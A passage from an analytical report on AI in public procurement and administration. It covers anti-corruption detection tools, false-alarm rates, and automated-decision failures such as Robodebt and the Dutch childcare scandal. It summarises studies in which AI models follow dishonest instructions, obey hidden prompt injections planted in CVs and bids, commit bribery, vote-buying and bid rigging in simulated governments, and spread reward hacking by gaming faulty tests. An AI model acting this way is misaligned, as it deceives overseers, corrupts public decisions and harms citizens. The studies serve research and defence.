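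In July 2025 the Dozorro team analysed 165 procurement procedures worth over 10 billion hryvnias (about 207 million euros) and found violations in 89 of them, most often inflated prices. U4 reports that the team's work prevented 133 million hryvnias (about 2.7 million euros) of inefficient spending in the first half of 2025. That is small compared with the 21 billion euros of transactions that Prozorro's analysis tools covered in 2023, but it excludes any savings from officials who behaved better because they might be watched.

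China intends to go further than any of these countries in using AI to evaluate bids. On 10 February 2026, its main economic planning agency and seven other bodies issued guidelines that list 20 uses of AI, from the tender notice to final supervision. Selected provinces and cities are to start using AI for crucial tasks by the end of 2026, with wider use across the country by the end of 2027. *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding to Boost Fairness* (Zhu, 2026) quotes an agency spokesperson who describes a shift from human-dominated evaluation to "AI-led review with human assistance". That would move bid evaluation from step 1 or 2 towards step 3 on the ladder of delegation. The guidelines also call for AI to supervise the review committees' decisions, so AI would both narrow the committees' discretion and make corrupt members more likely to be caught.

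So far China has a plan and some individual cases. NDTV's *China Enlists AI To Sniff Out Corruption In Public Bidding* summarises one case reported by the state broadcaster. In Zhejiang province, AI flagged possible misconduct in the tenders for several public projects. Investigators traced it to Feng Jiang, an administrator of state assets, who had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe members of review committees. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The case shows that a flag can lead investigators to actual bribery, but the broadcaster chose it for a series about corrupt officials and had no reason to include flags that uncovered no wrongdoing.

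### Whether corruption has fallen

Counts of alerts, audits and fines measure activity, and they can rise because a tool works well, because corruption is growing or because the agency has hired more staff. Showing that a tool reduces corruption requires comparing offices that use it with similar offices that don't. None of the published figures for Alice, BRIAS, Prozorro or Dozorro comes from such a comparison.

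Volunteers in Brazil built a bot called Rosie to check the expenses of members of congress and post suspicious claims on Twitter. It comes somewhat closer to showing that AI reduces corruption, because legislators' spending on meals fell by about 10 per cent after its launch. But there was no control group, and legislators may have cut back because of press coverage or for some unrelated reason.

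Researchers have run controlled experiments on monitoring without AI. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4 per cent to certainty cut missing expenditure by about eight percentage points. Engineers estimated the missing expenditure by working out what each road should have cost. The result supports the accountability term in Klitgaard's formula and suggests what AI could achieve if its alerts made audits much more likely. In a field experiment in Brazil, Freire, Galdino and Mignozzetti (2020) tested a phone app that let citizens monitor school construction and found no effect. The Indonesian villages expected an official auditor, whereas the Brazilian app relied on local governments to respond to complaints.

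Alice would be well suited to a randomized trial. In 2024 alone, 126 public bodies signed up for its alerts. If the comptroller had enrolled them in random order, it could have compared prices and the number of bidders between the early and late groups.

### Why most flags are wrong

Academic tests of these methods report high accuracy. In one cited by the OECD, algorithms detected collusion in past auctions with 81 to 95 per cent accuracy. Such figures can mislead when corrupt tenders are rare, as an example with invented rates shows.

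Suppose the tool reviews 191,000 tenders, about as many as Alice reviewed in 2023, and 1 per cent of them are corrupt. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of the corrupt tenders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones.

| Illustrative example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt tenders | 1,528 | 382 | 1,910 |
| Honest tenders | 9,455 | 179,635 | 189,090 |
| All tenders | 10,983 | 180,017 | 191,000 |

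The tool classifies about 95 per cent of tenders correctly, but only 1,528 of the 10,983 it flags, or about 14 per cent, are corrupt. Clean tenders are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces thousands of false alarms. A government that cancelled every flagged contract would cancel about six clean contracts for each corrupt one.

On the same numbers, the tool is still worth having. Suppose auditors have time for 203 cases, as many as Alice's alerts led to in 2023. They would expect to find about 28 corrupt tenders if they chose at random among the flagged ones, compared with two if they chose at random among all tenders. To improve on this, the developers should concentrate on reducing false alarms. If the tool caught every corrupt tender but still flagged 5 per cent of honest ones, only 17 per cent of its flags would be correct. If it instead caught the same share of corrupt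 tenders as now but flagged only 1 per cent of honest ones, 45 per cent would be correct.

Real results can be worse than the example. The *Relatório de Consultoria* (2026) of Brazil's defence ministry reviewed the ministry's 127 Alice reports for 2025. Of these, 29 contained an alert, and the reviewers judged only one alert well founded. One dismissed alert objected to a registration requirement. The ministry's evidence table, the *Matriz de Evidências*, explains that the winning firm had to show the registration only after the award and that the rule had excluded no bidder. This seems a fair reason, but 29 alerts are a small sample, and the ministry was judging alerts about itself and its own agencies.

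False alarms take up the time of the people who check them. U4 reports that auditors at Brazil's federal court of accounts, which runs its own version of Alice, complained of getting more emails than they could handle, so some alerts went unread. The comptroller's team now switches off the tests that perform worst.

### What the tools depend on

All these systems need usable data. BRIAS missed much of the market for years because it collected only large contracts. In 2015 its threshold for goods and services was 500 million won, and only 4 per cent of the contracts on the national procurement platform were that big. Secrecy also keeps data from outside tools, as with the tenders that Albania's AKSHI classified. Data on past corruption cover only the people who got caught. MARA, a model developed by Brazil's comptroller, uses earlier punishments to score civil servants for risk. Critics point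 out that it will direct most attention to agencies with strict internal oversight and little to those where nobody checks.

Acting on a flag also takes an investigator with legal powers. Son, who works in the Korean commission's bid-rigging division, compares BRIAS to a surveillance camera and says that it cannot directly prove an agreement between firms. Proof often comes from a cartel member who confesses in return for a reduced penalty. As of 2022, a single officer at the commission chose which cases to open, alongside other duties and without written criteria. Korea acknowledged in its submission to the OECD that this could lead to mistakes or bias. An officer in that position could also bury a case, and the software could not prevent this.

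The investigator also has to be independent, particularly when the suspect belongs to the government. Korea's commission has the easier task because it mostly fines companies. In China, anti-corruption investigators answer to the Communist Party, and most of the senior officials they would have to investigate are party members. They may pursue a provincial middleman vigorously but leave alone someone the leadership protects.

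Brazil's defence ministry illustrates a milder form of the problem. Its internal auditors used to assess Alice's alerts formally. The ministry now classes this work as advice, so when the auditors find an alert justified, they send guidance to the office responsible for the tender, which can correct or withdraw it. This may well fix honest mistakes faster, but it works less well if the office wrote the tender for a favoured firm, because the guidance then warns the people who rigged it. Alice's alerts also go to some users in the courts and the public prosecution service, so suspicions can be followed up outside the ministry. In Ukraine, Dozorro's alerts go to organisations outside the government, so a ministry cannot end the matter by ignoring an alert, but those organisations still need a prosecutor or a court to act on what they find.

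## How corruption can survive when an AI system decides

Alice, BRIAS and Dozorro look for corruption in human decisions. If an AI system awards the contract itself, nobody can bribe it, but the people who control it can sell its decisions, and bidders can write their bids to exploit it. The AI agents may also break the rules without anyone paying them to.

### Selling the settings

When software scores the five highway bids, discretion passes from the committee to the people who choose the scoring weights, write the system's instructions, select its data and approve its updates. Suppose the ministry's system gives two points for experience with a kind of quiet asphalt that only one firm has laid. An administrator who raises that to ten points has probably picked the winner, even though the system applies the same rule to every bid.

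The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International introduced the term "corrupt AI" in *The corruption risks of artificial intelligence* to describe the abuse of AI systems by public power holders for private gain. Its 2025 definition specifies that the abuse must be intentional, which excludes systems that treat people unfairly by accident. Its *Addressing Corrupt Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the examples of a system manipulated to direct funds to favoured regions or constituencies, and a policy model skewed to support a predetermined outcome.

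Transparency International's *Bribes for bias* explains why bribing an AI system's developer could be worse than bribing an official, who breaks the rules for one client. The developer can change the rules for everyone the system deals with. Fewer people work on each decision, so fewer can report wrongdoing, and those who remain may lose the skills to recognise it. Suppliers also tend to keep their code secret. These mechanisms are plausible, but the essay documents no case of someone selling a procurement system's settings, and the charges against the heads of Albania's AKSHI concern conventional tenders.

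### What people ask machines to do

A corrupt official still has to get the system to do what he or she wants. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 8,000 participants, on how people behave in that position.

In the basic task, a participant watched ten die rolls in private and reported the results, earning one US cent for a one and up to six cents for a six. Lying therefore paid, and nobody could catch an individual lie. Among people who reported their own rolls, 95 per cent were honest. Other participants had to leave the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

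| How the participant instructed the machine | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example data to train it | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate. About half did so, and their results were almost the same.

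Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating. Somebody who writes "when the die shows one, report six" has to spell out the lie, while somebody who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work it out and need not think about it. A minister who would never write "give my cousin's firm ten extra points" might ask a system to favour "proven local partners", or approve training data from years when the cousin kept winning. Of the three methods, written rules tempt people least to cheat and leave the clearest evidence of a dishonest instruction, so a ministry has good reason to insist on them.

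The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI agent. In the die-roll task, they found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans to. A further experiment used a tax task, in which participants earned money and owed 35 per cent of it to the Red Cross. On average, people wanted human agents to declare 85 per cent of their income and machines 83 per cent.

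The human and AI agents differed far more. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, found that GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent of fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task, compared with 42 per cent for human agents. In the tax task the figures were 61 and 26 per cent. The human agents often refused even though they would have earned a bonus for obeying. This matters for government because a corrupt minister normally needs help from subordinates, some of whom will refuse or talk, and a system that obeys removes that obstacle.

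Warnings to the AI agents reduced the cheating but usually did not stop it. Köbis and colleagues tried a general reminder about fairness, a statement that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. They put each message either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The flat ban at the end of the request worked best, but it is also the hardest to use widely because someone must foresee each kind of cheating and write a ban for it. In a ministry, the person with access to the instructions may be the one who wants to cheat.

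The four models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so their rates of obedience are a poor guide to current systems. Participants also had only a few cents at stake, whereas an official who rigs a tender risks prison. The finding about instructions should hold for longer than the finding about obedience, because it concerns people, and ministries will keep giving AI systems broad goals.

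Technical controls can reduce the number of insiders who are worth bribing. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four AI models as screeners of job applications. A user without authority told the system to waive a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. When given only the hiring rule, the models complied 65 per cent of the time. Telling them which users could authorise exceptions cut this to 6 per cent, and marking the user's words to distinguish them from the system's own instructions cut it to about 1 per cent. Authorised administrators could still make exceptions, which are sometimes necessary. But the experiment did not cover abuse of authority by these administrators, whom a dishonest bidder would most want to bribe.

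### Writing for the machine

A firm with no contacts in the ministry can try to influence the system by hiding instructions in its bid. An AI evaluator receives both its instructions and the evidence as text, and may confuse them. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a tool for detecting hidden instructions in documents, reports finding them in numerous CVs, almost all telling the AI reader to recommend the candidate. It also reports similar instructions in academic papers and theses. Some writers may only have wanted to find out whether a machine was reading their work.

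Unprotected systems are easy to fool in this way. Roy and colleagues placed instructions in CVs and found that models without safeguards followed them about 96 per cent of the time. Clearly separating the CV's text from the system's instructions reduced this to below 6 per cent at best. However, one of the four models still followed the planted instructions under a method that protected the others well. A ministry would therefore have to test the particular model it buys.

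Harmless-looking phrases that happen to please the evaluator are harder to deal with than hidden instructions, which are plainly illegitimate and can be found by a search. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, took 566 real CVs and rewrote the candidates' introductions to express different attitudes to AI, leaving their qualifications unchanged. All seven models they tested favoured candidates who expressed trust in AI over those who stressed checking its output and keeping people in charge. The margin, wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons, ranged from 42 to 81 percentage points. Differences in qualifications still had a larger effect, so a bidder who discovered such a preference would gain most when the competition was close. Roy and colleagues found that when a model compared two CVs, their order affected its choice, which an insider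 could also exploit.

AI also makes it easier to write a persuasive bid. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short proposal and a price. Before chatbots became common, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailored proposals, because workers who put effort into them were more likely to complete the job. After chatbots spread, tailoring no longer predicted success. When Galdin and Silbert modelled a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

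Results in that market can get worse even if nobody is corrupt. Many tenders award points for a written "quality of approach", and if every firm can produce an excellent text, those points no longer measure much. A corrupt evaluator could then give the highest mark to almost any bid and defend it.

A Polish case shows how competing bidders can act as a check. The contractor Exdrog submitted an abnormally low bid for road maintenance in the Małopolska region and had to justify its price. Its 280-page explanation, written partly by AI, cited tax documents that do not exist. Global Construction Review's *Contractor's road job bid thrown out over AI hallucinations* reports that competitors spotted the errors and appealed. Poland's National Appeals Chamber excluded the bid, although it attributed the false citations to carelessness rather than fraud. The competitors had a motive to read the explanation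 closely and the right to see it. An AI evaluator that judged only how convincing the explanation sounded could easily have accepted it.

### AI agents in government roles

Larger systems will use many AI agents that exchange work and messages, and these agents may break rules on their own. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, simulated whole governments made up of such agents. Each agent played an institution, such as the treasury, parliament or supreme court, with its own goals and powers. A separate program passed messages between the agents and determined the results of their actions.

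The researchers used three templates for the government. The "communist" template has 21 agents and concentrates power in a party leadership. The "socialist" one has 23 agents, an elected parliament and a formal role for labour organisations. The "US federal" one has 28 agents and separates the executive, legislature and courts. The labels refer to simplified scenarios, and the results are not evidence about real countries.

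Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged 28,112 segments of the transcripts. A run counted as having core corruption if at least one segment contained a sufficiently serious case of bribery, embezzlement, favouritism, bid rigging or a similar offence. The table gives the percentage of runs with core corruption, with the percentage for severe core corruption in brackets.

| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "US federal" |
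|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75 (50) | 30 (10) | 42 (17) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 (10) | 0 (0) | 60 (40) |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70 (60) | 50 (30) | 60 (50) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90 (70) | 80 (80) | 70 (70) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 (80) | 80 (50) | 100 (100) |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that government structure affects corruption more than the choice of model, at least for models that do not fail everywhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most striking example, with a core corruption rate of zero in the "socialist" template and 60 per cent in the "US federal" one.

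The table as a whole does not support that conclusion well. Average core corruption across the six models ranges from 57 per cent in the mildest template to 74 per cent in the worst, while the average across the three templates ranges from 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 100 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B. Models still vary more than templates without the two Qwen models that scored at least 80 per cent in every template, with template averages ranging from 40 to 61 per cent and model averages from 23 to 80. Structure has the larger effect in some narrower comparisons, such as one limited to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

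Each cell in the table also represents only 8 to 12 runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0 to 31 per cent in the "socialist" template and 26 to 88 per cent in the "US federal" one. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide between two templates about once in a hundred comparisons, but this is the widest of 18 such gaps in the table, so chance could still explain it.

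Even a real difference would be hard to interpret, because the templates differ in offices, economic rules and number of agents. More agents may also produce longer transcripts, and a single segment flagged as corrupt is enough to mark the whole run as corrupt. The judge did reasonably well in a check against human readers on 200 segments. The readers agreed with 82 per cent of its flags, and it found 74 per cent of the segments they considered corrupt. It is less clear whether the agents committed the corruption it flagged. One of the rubric's model examples describes fuel syndicates that bribe transport officers, which could be an event in the agents' imagined country.

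We learn little about government from the small Qwen models, which may simply lose track of the rules. Qwen3.5-4B did slightly worse than the larger Qwen3.5-9B, and the two commercial models did best, so Qwen3.5-4B is weak evidence for Vedanta and Kumaraguru's suggestion that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm the effect of structure. They also say that light safeguards reduce risk in some conditions, but they list the comparisons that would demonstrate this as not yet run.

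There is still reason to be cautious about clean test results, because a model that behaves well in one set of offices may behave badly in another. Nobody yet knows which features of the offices matter.

### Pay, secrecy and imitation

Smaller experiments are easier to interpret because they change one condition at a time. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, had groups of five AI agents play a game in which each agent received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute to a common fund. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally, so the group did best if everybody gave everything, but each agent earned most by giving nothing. In most versions, the agents elected one of their group as manager every five rounds, and the manager could reward or punish the others.

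Paying the manager a salary encouraged vote-buying. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen agents privately offered favours for votes. With a salary of five tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents started doing it too, and Qwen's rate more than doubled. GPT-4o agents never did. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok agents always kept their public promises about contributions when everybody could see whom the manager punished and why, but broke between 2 and 4 per cent of them when punishment was anonymous. Elections did little to correct this behaviour. Groups made up of one model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 4 of 48.

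The researchers told every agent to maximise its own earnings, which a sensible ministry would not do. They also ran each version only five times, so differences of a few percentage points may mean nothing. The spread of vote-buying to three more models after a single rule change is harder to dismiss.

Rule-breaking can also spread from one agent to the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. They were told not to use tricks to pass it, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly.

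Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their colleagues' work. When they saw a colleague's cheat that an automatic check had accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34 per cent) who then saw them in the record still cheated.

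Vaid also put a single cheater into networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. The share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but when honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82 per cent of agents then cheated despite them.

The same could happen in the roads ministry. Suppose an agent completing a tender file has no environmental certificate, so it enters an invented number and the form accepts it. Other agents read the file and learn that invented numbers pass. A firm without a certificate would benefit, though this would not be corrupt AI in Transparency International's sense, because no official gains from it. Vaid studied only programming tasks, mostly with one OpenAI model, and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it is unknown how often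 this would happen in an office. The choice of model clearly mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

### Logs, tests and corrections

Supporters of AI administration can reply that all these weaknesses are easier to manage in machines than in people. A system can record every instruction and every score. Before the system handles a real tender, a ministry can test it on thousands of mock ones that offer opportunities for corruption. Ministries can't test job applicants this way. When the ministry finds a fault, one update can fix every copy, whereas cleaning up a corrupt department takes years of investigations and trials.

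Logs are an advantage of AI systems, and Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. A record that somebody raised the asphalt score from two points to ten a week before the tender would give a prosecutor stronger evidence than a conversation in a corridor. A vague goal such as "favour proven local partners" is weaker evidence, because it could be an honest policy.

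The reasons a system records for its decisions can also mislead. In tests by Roy and colleagues, improper requests reversed 93 decisions, and each time the system's justification contained new errors or contradictions. An auditor who compared the justification with the original CV could catch many of them, but one who read only the justification might conclude that an unqualified candidate met every requirement.

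Officials can avoid the log by using an AI tool that nobody has approved. Washington Technology's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026), an opinion piece on American procurement, describes a losing bidder who alleged in early 2026 that an agency had let generative AI do the evaluators' work. The bidder dropped the argument for lack of evidence. The article points out that if evaluators use chatbots secretly, bidders will have no record to cite.

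Testing before appointment is valuable as long as the test resembles the job. Vaid's agents would have looked fairly honest if tested individually, and several of the models in the game by Seyedin and colleagues looked honest until the manager's job carried a salary. The ministry would have to test the whole team of agents with the goals, rewards and shared records they will have at work. It would also have to repeat the test after each change, since Roy and colleagues warn that a new model, prompt or set of permissions can alter the behaviour that justified the original decision. Otherwise a supplier could pass the test with one version and install another.

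Machines have their clearest advantage in correction. In one of Vaid's experiments, when agents had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem. When fresh agents took over with only the earlier agents' notes, 39 per cent cheated, close to the 32 per cent among agents that had never seen a cheat. A government cannot erase a department's knowledge of how to take bribes in this way. But a bribed developer could misuse the power to change every copy of a system at once, and U4 warns that a manipulated system could misallocate resources on a large scale before anyone notices. Correction also fails if the minister who must approve an update ordered the fault it would fix.

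AI could therefore replace many small opportunities for bribery with a few large ones. That may be an improvement, because a few people are easier to monitor than a thousand clerks, but only if someone outside the ministry monitors them. An independent auditor could keep its own copy of the logs, and the ministry could require two officials from different bodies to approve any change to the scoring.

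Transparency International wants to give researchers and civil society access to the system's code and data, with personal details masked. That would make favours harder to hide, but a firm with the full system could keep rewriting its bid until it scored well. A ministry could reduce this risk by publishing the scoring weights before the tender and releasing the rest after the award, in time for losing firms to appeal.

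## Errors at scale and the loss of appeal

An automated administration can do great harm without any bribery or rigging. The failure tends to follow the same steps. Officials turn a policy into a rule or statistical model that rests on an assumption that is false for some people. The software repeats the mistake in every similar case. The agency presumes the output is correct, which shifts the burden of proof to the citizen. When people complain, staff can't explain the result or lack the authority to change it. Human offices fail in these ways too, but rarely as fast or for as many people at once.

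### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The law based each person's benefit on their earnings in each fortnight, but tax records usually gave only annual earnings. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate a debt as if she had failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work. The assumption that earnings are spread evenly over the year holds for people with steady jobs, who seldom need benefits, but not for those who move in and out of work.

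The department wrote to people about the discrepancy, and if they did not reply or could not find old payslips, it used the averaged figure. Before automation, staff had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for payslips. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

Around the end of the year, recipients began comparing their letters online, and journalists reported the story. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge the ruling or apply it to anyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same problem could not cite the ruling. The scheme collapsed only when Deanna Amato took her debt to the Federal Court and the government conceded, in November 2019, that the debt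 was unlawful.

Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first class action settlement in 2021, said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. A royal commission found in 2023 that departmental lawyers had warned about income averaging before the scheme began, in 2014.

The government refunded what it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts, and group members shared a further A$112 million in 2022. That settlement did not take account of what the royal commission later uncovered, as SBS notes. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement, worth an additional A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have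 registered for a share, which works out at A$3,800 each on average. Those who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, while individually assessed payments will start in mid-2028. Even the remedy required citizens to act first, because people who missed the registration deadline get nothing from the new fund.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays childcare benefit in advance and calculates the final entitlement later, so it often asks for money back. In 2013 the tax authority adopted a risk model trained on past correct and incorrect applications. Its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that a high score suspended the family's payments and sent the file to an official, who could not see what had produced the score. Parents who asked which document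 was missing often got no answer.

The tax authority's reading of the law then made small mistakes ruinous. Under its "all or nothing" approach, parents who could not prove they had paid a small personal contribution had to repay the whole year's benefit. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), written by constitutional experts at the Council of Europe, reports that the annual amount was about €30,000 in some cases and that demands could reach back five years. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they recorded intent or gross negligence by default, which ruled out repayment in instalments. Between 2012 and 2019, the authority attached such a label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people, and in 94 per cent of cases it was unjustified.

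Parents appealed, and some won in the lower courts. The tax authority then went to the country's highest administrative court, which upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019. *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (DutchNews.nl, 2021) quotes Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, who argued that the law had not obliged the judges to approve such disproportionate demands.

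In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and the tax authority's own legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, warned of serious problems in a memo. Parliament did not receive the memo in full until December 2020. Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept up the pressure, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensation.

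The model was only partly to blame. Amnesty calls it a small part of the scandal, and the Venice Commission suggests that the root cause may have been a law that left officials no discretion. A human anti-fraud team also stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents, assuming that 80 per cent of them were "bad". The model helped select who would face the harsh rule, partly by citizenship.

About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). Each victim receives at least €30,000. The average is about €40,400, though about 60 per cent received exactly the minimum, the government told the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

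Parents who lost a home or a job can claim additional compensation, but this stage is slow. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) puts the number of such claims at over 20,000 by June 2026, with about 26,000 expected. By March the state had settled some 3,300. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that in September a foundation that handles many of the claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. The budget for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

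Compensation is also disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, a claim summarised in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Palmen rejects this, writing in her letter that the surviving records prove only that the tax authority sent parents a standard letter, not whether or how they replied. To settle the question, the ministry would have to reassess every family, which she refuses to do. If an agency keeps poor records of why it stopped payments, it will also struggle years later to identify the people it wronged.

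### Many officials and one system

These failures differ from ordinary mistakes mainly in that the errors are shared. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a benefits agency has 100,000 cases and one rule that is easy to misread. It can employ 1,000 officials to decide 100 cases each, or use one system to decide them all. Each official has a 5 per cent chance of misreading the rule and getting all 100 cases wrong. The system has the same chance of containing the misreading, which would make all 100,000 decisions wrong.

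| | 1,000 independent officials | One system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong decisions | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Typical result | 3,650 to 6,350 wrong | None wrong |
| Result in the worst 5 per cent of outcomes | About 6,200 or more wrong | 100,000 wrong |
| Average still wrong after everyone affected appeals | 250 | 5,000 |

Both average the same number of errors, but the chance that the officials get even 10,000 cases wrong is below one in a hundred million. If the system's chance of error falls to 2 per cent, its average drops to 2,000 errors, well below the officials' figure, but its worst case is still 100,000.

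The last row of the table assumes that an appeal means a fresh decision of the same kind. A different official has a 95 per cent chance of reading the rule correctly, so a second opinion removes most errors, but running the system again gives the same answer. Disagreement between officials can also alert people to mistakes, because two neighbours with identical circumstances and different results will suspect that something is wrong. If one system makes the same error in both cases, the neighbours have no difference to notice.

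Real officials make correlated errors because they attend the same training and read the same circulars. If *n* officials each have a chance *p* of misreading the rule, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 when they are independent, 1 when they are identical), the standard deviation of the share of wrong decisions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*). With 1,000 officials and *p* at 5 per cent, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points when ρ is 0, 6.9 points when ρ is 0.1, and 21.8 points when ρ is 1. Even a weak shared influence, with a ρ of 0.1, makes the spread of outcomes about ten times as wide. The "all or nothing" approach, which human officials applied, was a strong shared influence.

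One update can fix every copy of a system, but only if somebody makes it. In Australia the tribunal corrected individual debts for more than two years while the software kept producing new ones. Similarly, *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that AI regulation built on individual rights misses how AI systems reorganise decision-making at scale. An appeal system suited to automation would require the agency to check all similar cases whenever it loses one, and to stop collecting disputed debts in the meantime.

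People notice a shared error sooner when they can see one another's results. In August 2020, after the government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator adjusted teachers' proposed grades using a formula based partly on each school's past results. The formula lowered about 39 per cent of A-level grades. Pupils all got their results on the same morning, protests followed, and the government dropped the formula within four days. Robodebt's victims received their letters separately over several years, and many assumed that the mistake was their own.

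### What more capable AI would change

These were simple systems. Robodebt divided annual income into fortnightly averages, the English formula used ordinary statistics, and the Dutch model used a risk score. A current AI system could read a payslip, and would probably point out that annual averages can't establish fortnightly income. It could also tell a parent which signature was missing. Such crude assumptions should become rarer, which would spare many people harm.

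Other causes would persist. Australian ministers wanted savings, and the Dutch tax authority had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection. Both governments ignored warnings from their own lawyers, and could ignore warnings from an AI system just as easily. A system that applied the "all or nothing" approach without error would still have ruined the same families. Who bears the burden of proof is also a choice about procedure, and better software does not change it.

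Shared errors could become rarer but harder to detect. Journalists could explain income averaging in a paragraph, but a subtle misjudgement by a system that is usually right may affect only people with an unusual combination of circumstances. Using several systems as a check helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

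### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The usual remedy is to have a person check the output, and a case from Michigan gives a rough idea of how much this helps. From 2013 to 2015 the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. The agency later reviewed 62,784 of its fraud findings. It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 that the software had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which a person had taken some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to human involvement. Even so, human involvement was a poor safeguard, because 44 per cent of the fraud findings made with it were reversed.

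Experimental evidence of automation bias among officials is mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a simulated personnel decision using a prediction and other evidence that contradicted it. Those who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert. In the second study, 904 participants from outside the civil service followed predictions from either source more readily when they matched an ethnic stereotype. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because the childcare scandal had just made them wary.

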